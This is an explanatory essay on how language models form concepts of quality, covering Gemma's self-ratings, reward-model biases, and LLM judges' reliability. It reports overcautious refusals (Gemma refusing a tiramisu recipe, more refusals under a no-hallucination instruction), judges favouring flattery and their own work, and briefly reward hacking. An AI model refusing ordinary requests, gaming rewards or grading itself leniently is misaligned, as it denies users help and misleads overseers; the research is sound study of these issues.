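The best-known result came from an informal early experiment. Hewitt and colleagues had trained a new word to mean single-sentence answers, and they asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", made up a pronunciation, and listed words such as "no", "lack" and "absence". This looked like a failure, but the researchers still tried asking Gemma for "a lack answer".

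The mean length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe in this way, Gemma named mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers in one-word sentences and finished with "Repeat."

Hewitt and colleagues count "lack" as a machine-only synonym because people don't normally use the word to ask for brevity. They also include "unrivaled", and asking for an unrivaled answer closed 25% of the gap to flattery.

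*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's blog post on the work, suggests why "lack" might fit. The post explains that the training answers were terse as well as one sentence long. The researchers had named the concept after the number of sentences, but the examples also taught a style. Simply asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the clipped tone of a "lack" answer. "Lack" seems to capture some of that style, although "statement" is much better at reducing the number of sentences.

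It is less certain that the synonym is machine-only. A person asked for "a lack answer" might guess that the answer should lack something and keep it short. The researchers relied on their own sense of the word and reported no test with other people.

Models might also guess that the user wrote "lack" by mistake and meant "laconic", even though, as the paper notes, the two words share no word pieces and so don't overlap in the model's input. According to a third-party summary of the version that Hewitt and colleagues published in 2026, "lack" also cut GPT-5's answers from 29 sentences to 5.5, and GPT-5 sometimes mentioned "laconic". If that guess explains the effect, the models were correcting an apparent mistake and then applying a concept that people share. The GPT-5 result would still show that the effect isn't limited to Google's models, which may have similar training.

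### Traces of the starting word

Many of Gemma's stranger synonyms have another possible explanation. Each new word began with the embedding of an existing one, and some of the synonyms resemble that starting word:

| Starting word | Concept | Synonyms Gemma gave |
|---|---|---|
| accurate | Short answer | exact, precise, accurate, identical |
| accurate | Long answer | detailed, extensive, lengthy, prolific |
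| accurate | One sentence | statement, declaration, record, text |
| single | Frequent use of "like" | solitary, lone, isolated, single |
| single | Flattery | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique |
| single | Refusal | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient, nonfunctional |
| single | Wrong answer | small, tiny, little, mini |

Gemma's lists for the short-answer word and the "like" word both include the starting word. In one reply about the "like" word, Gemma went on to discuss the concept of "single". "Unrivaled" could be a blend, since it combines praise with the idea of being the only one.

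The starting words also affect Gemma's answers without any training. Asking for an "accurate" answer cut the average length from 787 words to 597, closing 27% of the gap to the short training answers. "Exact" closed 36% and "precise" 48%. So Gemma may have produced these words because the new embedding still resembled "accurate", and they may have passed the plug-in test because they tend to shorten Gemma's answers anyway. If so, the test would not show that Gemma's explanation came from the meaning of its new word, only that asking Gemma for exactness makes its answers shorter, which is perhaps surprising.

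*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) gives some reason for caution. The researchers trained strings of embeddings that made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, perform tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Some strings worked almost as well as the best ones, even though the nearest real words spelled out an unrelated text, such as the instructions for a different task. An embedding can therefore be close to one meaning but have the effect of another. The comparison with new words is loose, because the researchers started from the unrelated text and deliberately kept the embeddings near it. Such strings were also harder to find when they had only four embeddings, and a new word has just one.

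A model's description of a new word doesn't always reflect the word it started from. The new word for long answers started from "accurate", but Gemma described it as "lengthy" and "extensive". Park and colleagues started both of their new words from "general". Mistral's synonyms included "brief" and "succinct" for one and "childlike" and "simple" for the other, with no sign of "general". Mistral also described the second word with made-up words such as "Poornessily", which the researchers think were failed attempts to write the new word itself.

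Hewitt and colleagues used only one starting word for each concept, so their results can't settle whether Gemma's synonyms are traces of that word or reflect what the examples taught. A control would be to train the same concept several times, starting from "accurate", "single", unrelated words and a random embedding. The synonyms "exact" and "precise" are traces if they appear only when training starts from "accurate", but they reflect the examples if similar synonyms appear whatever the start. It would also help to plug in synonyms of the starting word that Gemma did not offer and see how much they shorten the answers.

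No published study seems to have run this control. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) taught new words to a Llama model by a related method, and they say the relationship between learned and existing embeddings remains unexplored.

### A concept defined by another model

In their last experiment, Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a concept that no person had judged or could easily recognise. An answer counted as "likely" if its average probability under Gemini exceeded that of a reference answer by a fixed margin. This is a machine concept, but it comes from Gemini rather than Gemma.

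The researchers trained ~likely together with a word for shorter answers and a word for answers with more numbers. They compared the new words with few-shot prompting, which here meant putting five examples in the prompt. When they asked for likely answers, Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with few-shot prompting. For short answers, few-shot prompting did better, with 92% against 74% for the new word. So the new word helped most where the concept was hard to learn from a few examples.

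What Gemma learned is less clear, since shorter answers were often more likely ones. Requests with ~short produced a likely answer 72% of the time, slightly more often than requests with ~likely. Hewitt and colleagues argue that Gemma doesn't simply write less, because only 4% of its answers were short when they asked for likely answers with numbers. But only 24% of those answers were likely. The requests for all three properties support their view better, since 67% of the answers were likely and only 39% were short. Gemma probably learned something beyond length, though length may explain much of its success.

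This word was a good candidate for self-verbalization, because a description from Gemma could have told people something they didn't know about Gemini, but the paper doesn't include one.

### One word, two meanings

A model's reading of an ordinary English word can also differ from the human concept. Sastre and Rosá studied "recasting", a technique in which a language teacher repeats a learner's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the mistake. They told Llama 3.1 8B to use recasting when replying to sentences by Uruguayan schoolchildren learning English. Llama recast only 17% of the sentences that contained errors and explicitly corrected 78%.

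They then trained a new word on eight paragraphs that defined the technique, with the new word in place of "recasting". This raised the share of recasts to 62%. Llama applied the technique more broadly when the same paragraphs were in the prompt. The share of recasts rose to 94%, but Llama also "corrected" 90% of the sentences that had no errors, compared with 54% for the new word.

Sastre and Rosá found a similar result when they told Llama not to generate "hallucinations", the usual term for false statements that a model makes up. Its false answers to a set of factual questions fell from 29% to 19%, but its correct answers also fell, from 25% to 16%, because it declined to answer more often. People who give this instruction want fewer false answers and just as many correct ones.

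"Recasting" names both a human concept, which teachers define, and a machine concept, which is whatever Llama does in response to the word. A developer building a language tutor should judge Llama's replies by the teachers' definition. Someone predicting those replies needs to know that Llama usually responds to the word by correcting the mistake openly.

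## Gemma's scores for its own answers

The human and machine concepts are easy to tell apart in recasting. They are harder to separate in a model's rating of an answer, because the model sets the rating but people helped shape it. In their first paper on new words, Hewitt and colleagues tried to capture Gemma's standard for a good answer in a single word.

### A word trained on Gemma's ratings

The experiment used a version of Gemma from 2024 with two billion parameters, which is older and smaller than the one that learned the seven human concepts. It had four steps:

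1. Take 50 questions from LIMA, a collection of varied requests, and have Gemma answer each one seven times.
2. Have Gemma rate every answer. The prompt asked how good the response was, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and told Gemma to discuss the rating before giving a number. It offered no criteria.
3. For each question, pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the question if all seven scores are the same.
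4. Train a new word, here called ~good, by the method in the previous section. The request is "Give me a response you think is ~good", the high-scoring answer is the chosen one, and the low-scoring answer is the rejected one.

The researchers then asked for answers that were "extremely ~good" and "extremely not ~good", although neither phrase had appeared in training. When they used the first phrase to ask for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma gave a "Classic Tiramisu Recipe" with a list of ingredients, in a style they describe as effusive. When they used the second, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. This fits the ratings, since refusals often scored lowest among Gemma's own answers.

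To check this, the researchers generated 50 answers with each phrase and had Gemma score them. The "extremely ~good" answers averaged 3.8 and the "extremely not ~good" answers averaged 3.2. Gemma strongly tended to give 4 out of 5, which probably kept the averages close together.

### A gap of 0.6 points

The gap is evidence that the new word, ~good, tracks Gemma's scoring. Gemma also handled ~good in a negated phrase it had never seen, so the word behaves somewhat like an ordinary adjective.

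The meaning of ~good is less clear. Suppose Gemma gave a 4 to 37 of the "extremely not ~good" answers and a 1 to the other 13, all of them refusals. The average would be 3.2, and ~good might mean little more than "an answer rather than a refusal". The gap between the two sets' averages is probably not luck, since it would be more than twice its standard error even if both sets of scores varied as much as in this example. Comparing the averages again without the refusals would show whether ~good captures anything else.

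The paper also gives no average for Gemma's ordinary answers. If Gemma usually gives a 4, then 3.8 may be no higher than its score for answers written without the new word. Asking for ~good answers would then have no effect on the score, and the whole gap would come from the negated phrase. The paper makes no comparison with plain English either, and a request for an "extremely not good" answer might also produce refusals.

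Gemma wrote the answers, scored them for training and scored the final results. That is reasonable for testing whether the word ~good matches Gemma's scores, but any quirk in the scoring affects both the training and the final results, so it can go unnoticed. For example, if Gemma gave extra points for headings, ~good would come to mean answers with headings, and Gemma would then score those answers highly. The final scores therefore don't measure whether people would find the ~good answers better.

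Nobody tried to predict Gemma's scores either, as a learning evaluation would require. In the version that Kim and colleagues suggest, the person first talks to the model about what it rates as a good response and learns, for example, that it rates flowery language highly. A person who always guessed 4 for Gemma would often be right without having learned anything, so it would be better to show people two answers with different scores and ask which one Gemma rated higher.

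Hewitt and colleagues had a practical use in mind for such a word. If a model's concept of "good" matched the human one except that it favoured longer answers, a user could ask for ~good answers but tell the model to keep them short. People would still have to judge whether the short answers were good.

### The sources of one score

When Gemma gives an answer a 4, part of the score's meaning comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who supplied the word "good", the five-point scale and the rule that 5 is best. They did not specify whether a good answer is accurate, friendly or brief, or how to rate a refusal, so the rest of the meaning had to come from Gemma's training.

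Gemma's basis for scoring its own answers came partly from pretraining. According to *Gemma* (2024), a report by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, the two-billion-parameter model trained on three trillion tokens, or pieces of words, mostly from English web pages, mathematics and code. A model that learns to predict the reviews and comments on such pages can link words like "good" to features of a text. The team also used simple rules and classifier models to remove low-quality material, and gave high-quality data more weight towards the end of pretraining. Judgments of quality, some made by machines, therefore shaped Gemma's training data.

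*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) found evidence that pretraining affects the scores given by reward models, which are language models retrained to score answers as people would. One developer had trained two reward models on the same human preferences, one starting from Gemma and the other from Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten reward models, those built on Gemma tended to give higher ranks to words about relationships, and those built on Llama to words about individual goals and ability.

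The researchers then compared the probabilities that Gemma and Llama models with only pretraining gave to 82 nouns as answers to such questions. The same difference appeared, and it reversed, as expected, when the question was about the worst thing ever. Further training on people's preferences narrowed the difference between reward models. These are one-word answers, and a reward model is not the same as Gemma prompted to rate a recipe, but two models can evidently have different leanings before they are trained on people's preferences.

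Post-training added the standards of an assistant. The Gemma Team first trained the model on example answers, some written by people and some by other models. It then collected pairs of answers in which human raters had marked the better one, and fitted a reward model r to them. For two answers a and b, the reward model estimates

P(a is preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Finally, the team trained Gemma to write answers for which r is high.

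This training rewarded Gemma for writing answers, not grading them, so it could only affect Gemma's ratings indirectly. The formula also depends only on the difference between r(a) and r(b), so adding a point to every reward would not change its result. Preferences of this kind can teach a model that one answer is better than another, but not that either deserves a 4. Gemma's tendency to give 4s probably came from elsewhere, such as ratings in web text or in the example answers.

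The low scores for refusals are harder to explain. *Gemma* reports that the team included training examples that encouraged hedging and refusals, because these improved the model's factual accuracy, yet Gemma still rated refusals poorly. Perhaps the raters usually preferred an answer to a refusal, or perhaps Gemma applied a general association between "good" and "helpful". Either way, a model can follow different standards when it writes and when it scores, much as GPT-4o did when it wrote verse and when it explained rhyme.

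Gemma's concept departs from the human one wherever people would score an answer differently, and Hewitt and colleagues give one possible example. One question asked why the stock market wasn't "dropping like a stone" with all the bad news. Gemma gave a 3 to an answer that called the premise incorrect and a 4 to one that explained that correlation doesn't imply causation. The researchers see this as part of a wider pattern of Gemma giving low scores to answers that refuse or dispute the premise, even when they are right to do so.

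The example is not very convincing. The lower-scoring answer disputed the premise by stating that markets typically fall on bad news, which does not show that this market was falling. Many people would score it lower too. The researchers collected no human ratings, so nobody knows how far Gemma's scores differ from people's.

Where Gemma's scores differ from people's ratings, the difference may also come from people. If raters in post-training disliked all refusals, Gemma could have learned to give low scores even to justified ones. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt describes machine concepts as a synthesis of pretraining text, reinforcement learning signals and quirks of a model's architecture, and only the quirks have no obvious human content.

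### What share of the score is human?

One might hope to measure each source and work out that a score is, say, 60% human. An invented example shows why this doesn't work. A developer has one answer scored by a base model and by its post-trained version. Each scores it once with a plain prompt and once with a rubric, which is a written list of what to reward:

| | Plain prompt | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
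| Base model | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Post-trained model | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The rubric adds 0.4 points with the base model and 1.0 with the post-trained one. Post-training adds 0.6 points with the plain prompt and 1.2 with the rubric. Together they add 1.6 points, which is 0.6 more than the sum of their separate effects (0.4 and 0.6), perhaps because post-training taught the model to follow a rubric.

How much credit the rubric gets therefore depends on the order in which we add the two. If the rubric comes first, it gets 0.4 and post-training gets 1.2. If post-training comes first, it gets 0.6 and the rubric gets 1.0. A common compromise is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages over all the possible orders:

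prompt: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7

training: (1.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.9

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) applies this method to model judges that work through checklists. The two shares add up to 1.6, as they should, but the method splits the joint 0.6 equally, and the four scores don't require that. One could also argue for assigning the shares in the order of events. Training happens before prompting, so the prompt would get 1.0.

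The shares also depend on how many sources we count. Suppose we count post-training as two stages, and the joint 0.6 appears only with both stages and the rubric. The Shapley method would then split that 0.6 three ways instead of two. The prompt's share would fall from 0.7 to 0.6, although none of the four scores had changed.

All of this concerns only the 1.6 points above the starting score of 3.0. The starting score already depends on the human text the base model learned from and on the wording of the plain prompt. We can't measure those contributions in the same way, because an untrained network would respond to the prompt with random pieces of words, and a trained model without a prompt would not give a score at all.

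Even if we agreed on how much to attribute to the prompt and how much to training, we still would not know how much to attribute to people, because both can contain work by people and by machines. People can write a rubric, but so can the model that uses it, and *RubricBench* (2026), a test for model judges, includes both kinds. The Gemma Team used both people's preferences and answers written by models in post-training. It also used a larger model to help choose the training data.

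In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a two-by-two experiment on a related question. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as changing one's choice when the same facts are described differently. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the set of example dialogues that developers had used to post-train each one. They trained each model on each set three times to see how much of the result was chance. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their dialogues.

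The scores before post-training barely showed this. One bias was judging a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, OLMo's score went from 0.04 before post-training to −0.32 after post-training on its original dialogues, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. Pretraining's contribution may appear only after later training, so a base model's score can be a poor guide to it.

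Itzhak and colleagues could tell which source mattered more for the models, dialogues and biases they tested. They did not put a percentage on pretraining's contribution, and a different pair of models might have produced a different result. Their findings about cognitive biases might also not apply to quality scores.

### Comparisons that have answers

A developer can still learn a lot about a score by changing one thing at a time. The simplest comparison keeps the model and the answers fixed and changes the prompt. In the invented example, adding the rubric raises the post-trained model's score by 1.0. *RubricBench* makes this kind of comparison by testing the same judge with no rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote, and with one people wrote. For Gemma, a developer could add to the prompt that refusing a dangerous request is good. If justified refusals then scored much higher, the original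 scores were low at least partly because the original prompt left this out.

The developer can also keep the prompt and the answers fixed and change the training stage. In the example, post-training raises the score by 0.6 with the plain prompt. This comparison is harder to interpret because a base model may not carry out the task. It might continue the prompt with another question, or produce a number that has little to do with the answer. Adding a few scored examples to the prompt would help, but the post-trained model should then get the same examples.

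An average score may not show what a training stage changes. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, compared reward models built from three successive stages of Tulu 8B, a post-trained version of Llama. Their average results were very similar, but those built from the two later stages did better in most areas and worse on safety than those built from the first.

Neither comparison shows whether a score is closer to the human concept. To find that out, the developer has to have people score the same answers and decide whose ratings count. Suppose teachers give the answer in the example an average of 3.5. Then the post-trained model's score with the plain prompt, 3.6, was close to the teachers' average, and the rubric moved it more than a point away. So a rubric can make a model's score less like people's scores even if people wrote all of it.

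One reason this can happen is that written criteria miss part of what people value. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, trained some models directly on texts and people's choices, and others only on each text's scores from written criteria and simple programs. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, the model trained directly on the texts ranked a popular story above a less popular one about 79% of the time. The criteria-based approach reached at most about 71%, even after allowing for useful criteria that the researchers had not found. Upvotes are not the same as ratings of quality, and Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the whole gap is knowledge that people can't put into words. But if a model's scores still differ from people's after several rewrites of the rubric, the missing part may be something a rubric can't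 capture.

The three comparisons work best together. To investigate Gemma's low scores for refusals, a developer could first have people rate the refusals to separate the justified ones from those like the tiramisu refusal. The developer could then add the missing criterion to the prompt and have Gemma score the justified refusals again. If the scores stayed low, and the base model rated the same refusals higher with the same prompt, post-training would be the likely cause. Retraining the model would then probably help more than rewriting the prompt further.

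## Model judges and reward models: how far instructions and human ratings fix the score

Hewitt and colleagues gave Gemma a five-point scale and almost no guidance on what to reward. Developers who depend on a model's scores usually give it more guidance, either by writing out what they want or by training it on people's choices. Both can bring the scores closer to a human concept, but both leave some of the decision to the model.

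### Two ways to produce a score

A model judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare answers. The prompt contains the question, the answer, the criteria and the scale. The judge replies with a score, often with a written reason. Many developers now use a checklist, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe the usual procedure. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts:

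score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

A criterion with a negative weight, such as recommending a dangerous dose, lowers the score of any answer that meets it.

Suppose a rubric is used to score the three paragraphs on why the sky is blue that a teacher thought no child would get through. It gives one point for staying under 100 words, two for saying that air scatters blue light more than red, and three for being clear to a seven-year-old. The answer is too long, but it explains the scattering. If a model judge rates it as clear, it scores (2 + 3)/6, or about 0.83, whereas the teacher would give it 2/6, or about 0.33. Although people wrote the rubric and chose the weights, half of the score depends on who decides whether a seven-year-old could follow the answer.

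A judge can also give the same answer different scores at different times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) therefore treats each score as a noisy measurement and averages several. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. In one of the paper's examples, an answer tells a user that giving ChatGPT information in a chat is called "training" the model. This is wrong, since a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the written assessment calls the answer accurate and up to date.

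A reward model, like the one the Gemma Team used, learns only from people's choices between pairs of answers, without written criteria. The developer usually starts from a language model and replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. After training, the reward model can score any answer, including kinds that no rater compared. A developer can change what a model judge rewards by editing its prompt, but changing a reward model normally takes new comparisons and more training.

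### Same answers, different instructions

Several recent experiments kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. In the simplest, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the rating scale. They kept the criteria but made 1, rather than 5, mean "excellent", then subtracted each reversed score from 6 to convert it back. A judge that follows the words should give the same rating either way. They tested seven judges on five collections of answers, including SummEval, which contains 1,600 summaries of news articles with human ratings. They also ran the original rubric twice, because a judge may disagree with itself even under identical instructions.

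On SummEval, Gemma 4 31B, a much larger and newer model than the Gemma in the previous section, repeated its score 97.7% of the time with the original rubric. After the scale was reversed, its scores matched the originals only 80.8% of the time. GPT-5.4 was less consistent with the original rubric, but its agreement fell less, from 86.2% to 81.9%. Reversing the scale reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and collection, and in 25 of them the drop was clearly more than chance. So the digit itself affects how a judge scores, perhaps because high numbers usually mean good things in the text that models learn from. Averaging the scores from the two directions brought them slightly closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons.

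*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, by Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), reports more reassuring results. Ten models rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity, using four scales and three levels of detail in the prompt. At least ten people also rated each sentence. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, the models' average ratings were typically within 0.11 points of people's.

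Changing only the rating scale could shift a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from a scale from −3 to 3, on which the judges overestimated toxicity. The researchers suspect that the judges treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Without that scale, the average difference was only 0.07. More detailed prompts brought the toxicity ratings closer to people's but made almost no difference to the sentiment ratings. People agreed with each other more on sentiment than on toxicity.

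The same judges also received 600 difficult exam questions, each with a model's answer and the correct one, and decided whether the model's answer was right. Their verdicts were 96.5% accurate on average. That figure is probably slightly too high, because for most items the researchers treated the verdict that nearly all the judges shared as correct. Accuracy also doesn't show whether mistakes were too lenient or too strict, which depended on the prompt and even more on the model. With a short prompt, 81.3% of the mistakes were too lenient, compared with 52.4% with a long one. On items where nearly all the judges agreed, every mistake by Gemini 3.7 Flash was too lenient and every mistake by GPT-5.5 was too strict.

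Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested smaller additions to a prompt. They used 1,753 questions from *RewardBench 2*, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 1 to 10, and succeeded if it gave the correct answer the highest score without a tie. Adding one sentence about what to focus on, such as valid reasoning for maths questions, raised its success rate from 71.7% to 74.7%. The rate rose by 12 points on maths questions but did not improve on questions with exact formatting instructions. Adding an example answer with its score raised the success rate by one or two points. An example from a different subject helped as much as a good answer from the same subject, so the examples probably taught the judge how to use the scale more than what makes an answer good.

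Averaging eight scores for each answer helped far more than the added sentence, raising the success rate to 81.5% with the original prompt. Much of the judge's failure therefore came from noise and ties, which had affected a fifth of the questions. A developer could easily mistake this for a sign that the judge had the wrong idea of quality.

A judge can also rank answers fairly well and still give scores that differ from people's. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that judge answers about images. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores correlated best with human ratings but matched them exactly only 32% of the time. All three models' scores clustered towards the middle of the scale, and the models often gave about 3 to answers that people had given 1.

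### Preferences that people don't fully share

Some of a judge's preferences don't come from its instructions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs of answers, with three people judging each pair. Four reward models and three model judges chose between the same kinds of pairs.

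Overall, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some conflict is normal, since one person will often disagree with a majority of three, but the differences were also systematic. The model judges preferred the more flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. By contrast, the reward models and people both strongly preferred lists, and disagreed in only about 15% of cases. A preference for lists is therefore poor evidence that a model's concept of quality differs from the human one.

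A model judge may interpret a feature differently from people even when the instruction names it. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges and people rated how verbose responses were. The judges' ratings correlated with response length at 0.87, while people's correlated at 0.44. People may have been thinking of needless words, which a long answer doesn't necessarily contain.

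Model judges also tend to favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question with the authorship hidden. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed that same answer. The answer's quality can't explain the difference, because all the models ranked the same text. The preference appeared whether or not the prompt included written criteria.

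Revealing the models' names slightly weakened this preference, so the models don't seem to have been favouring their own names. A simpler explanation is that a model applies the same standard of quality when it writes and when it judges. That standard would be a stable machine concept of quality, but the model would still be a poor judge of its own answers against others'. Ansari and colleagues compared the models only with each other, so we can't tell from this result whose rankings doctors would have preferred.

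Other researchers think that some reports of self-preference are measurement errors. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. The paper recommends checking how often the judge prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. In an experiment with ten judges, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6 scored its own work 1.09 points higher than other models' work, while a small Qwen model scored its own 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for other differences.

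### What human ratings change in a reward model

A reward model's odd preferences can come from the people who trained it. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind their four reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, the raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can turn a slight tendency like this into a general rule. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. (A model trained to earn high rewards may then learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates, which a later section discusses.)

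The researchers partly corrected the problem by retraining the reward models with extra pairs of answers in which the exaggerated one lost. The models then disagreed with people 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%.

Other preferences come from the base model. As the previous section described, reward models built on Gemma tend to favour words about relationships, and those built on Llama favour words about individual goals. To find out how many human ratings it would take to remove this difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small versions of Gemma and Llama, with the same comparisons and settings for both.

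With about 77,000 comparisons, the two reward models moved closer together during the first third of training and then stayed about the same distance apart. The Gemma-based one came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based one came to rank "families" and "marriages" higher. In further runs with up to 106,000 comparisons, more data narrowed the difference, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed to be needed to eliminate it. But reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both others after 100,000. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team used a training method designed to preserve more of the base model.

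One likely reason is that the comparisons don't settle many questions. Few raters of chatbot answers ever have to choose between love and freedom, so the base model's leanings still matter for such questions. The experiments show that identical human ratings can produce different concepts in different models. They don't show which reward model is closer to people or, for the reasons in the previous section, what percentage of a score is human.

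### People revise their standards

Comparing a model's scores with people's assumes that people know what they want before they start rating. Shankar and colleagues questioned this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study in which nine practitioners graded model outputs and developed criteria for automatic evaluation. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. The researchers called this "criteria drift".

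A teacher might mark twenty answers about the sky for accuracy, notice that the accurate ones are unreadable, and mark the rest for both accuracy and clarity. The teacher would call all of these scores "how good the answer is", but the early ones follow a different rule from the later ones. A model judge that disagrees with the early scores may not be wrong, so the teacher should re-mark the first twenty answers before using their scores to test anything.

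People can also disagree when the criteria are fixed. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature marked 30 essays with the same 100-point rubric. They agreed only weakly on creativity and natural phrasing. Essays by language models got higher totals on average because they did well on organisation and formal features, while student essays led or tied on the creative criteria. A rubric with more points for creativity could have changed the totals even if the markers' judgements of each essay stayed the same.

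Model judges may hide such disagreements. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) concerns a Thai bar exam marking rubric with two legitimate readings. The human examiners split over which to use, but only one of 26 model judges leaned towards the minority's reading. A developer who consulted only the models would probably conclude that the rubric was clear.

The choice of human raters can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) estimated the quality of the SummEval summaries from the ratings of several small open models. The estimates from the seven largest had a correlation of 0.41 with estimates from all eight human raters, five of whom were crowd workers. When only the three experts were used for comparison, the same model ratings gave a correlation of 0.69.

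### Does a detailed rubric make the score human?

For criteria that people can check without the judge, most of these problems come from vague instructions, and a sufficiently detailed rubric would turn the score into a human concept. If a judge passes a 130-word answer as "under 100 words", the judge is wrong, and the developer can replace it with a program that counts words.

Narrow criteria that require some reading can come close to this. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 narrow rubric items, although the annotators were two of the paper's authors. Kim, Kim and colleagues found that for six of their seven judges, reversing the scale had the least effect on ratings of a summary's consistency with its source, and more effect on ratings of coherence and relevance, which have no such external reference. *Grading Scale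 Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a similar pattern when judges rated the same items on different scales.

A model judge can misapply a criterion even when people can check it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could verify, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass failing code when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. But 97% of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio describes a small number of mistakes. Perhaps a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code often misunderstands it again when judging the result. On simple formatting rules, only two of the twelve judges clearly favoured themselves.

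Cong and colleagues called a rating of a summary "hard" if raters' scores were far from what their usual strictness and the summary's overall quality would predict. For consistency with the source, 75% of the ratings were hard for the models and 51% for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones might do better. Still, the models' scores were steadier on coherence, where there is less to check them against, and a developer could mistake that steadiness for accuracy.

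For criteria without an outside check, a clearer rubric may only make the judges agree with each other. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) split existing rubrics into 75 smaller criteria and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the ones that a panel of five judges disagreed on. On a sample of 400 SummEval summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The rewriting used no human ratings, so nothing steered the new wording towards what the experts meant.

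Adding human examples works better, though not for every judge. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added background information and three scored essays to a marking rubric. On one essay task, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters rose on all five criteria, from 0.45 to 0.55 for word choice. With the same additions, Llama 3.1 70B's agreement fell on three of the five, from 0.55 to 0.51 for word choice.

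A judge may not base its overall score on the stated criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites figures comparing judges' overall verdicts with their own scores on each criterion. The criterion scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Calculating the total from a checklist with fixed weights avoids this problem, but the judge still interprets each item.

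A program can check the word limit in the rubric for the sky answer, and anyone who knows the physics can check the line about scattering. "Clear to a seven-year-old" counts for half the score, and a longer definition of clarity would give the judge more words to interpret. The developer could instead ask some seven-year-olds to explain the answers back, and compare the judge's verdicts with how well the children did.

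## Probes for truth: how a prompt changes the concept that is found

A model judge's scores change with its prompt. Reading the model's activations instead of its written answers may not avoid this, because the model computes its activations from the prompt. A different prompt may therefore lead a researcher to a different concept. Truth is a natural concept to start with, because we can look up whether Paris is in France but not whether an answer is clear.

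### Contrast-consistent search

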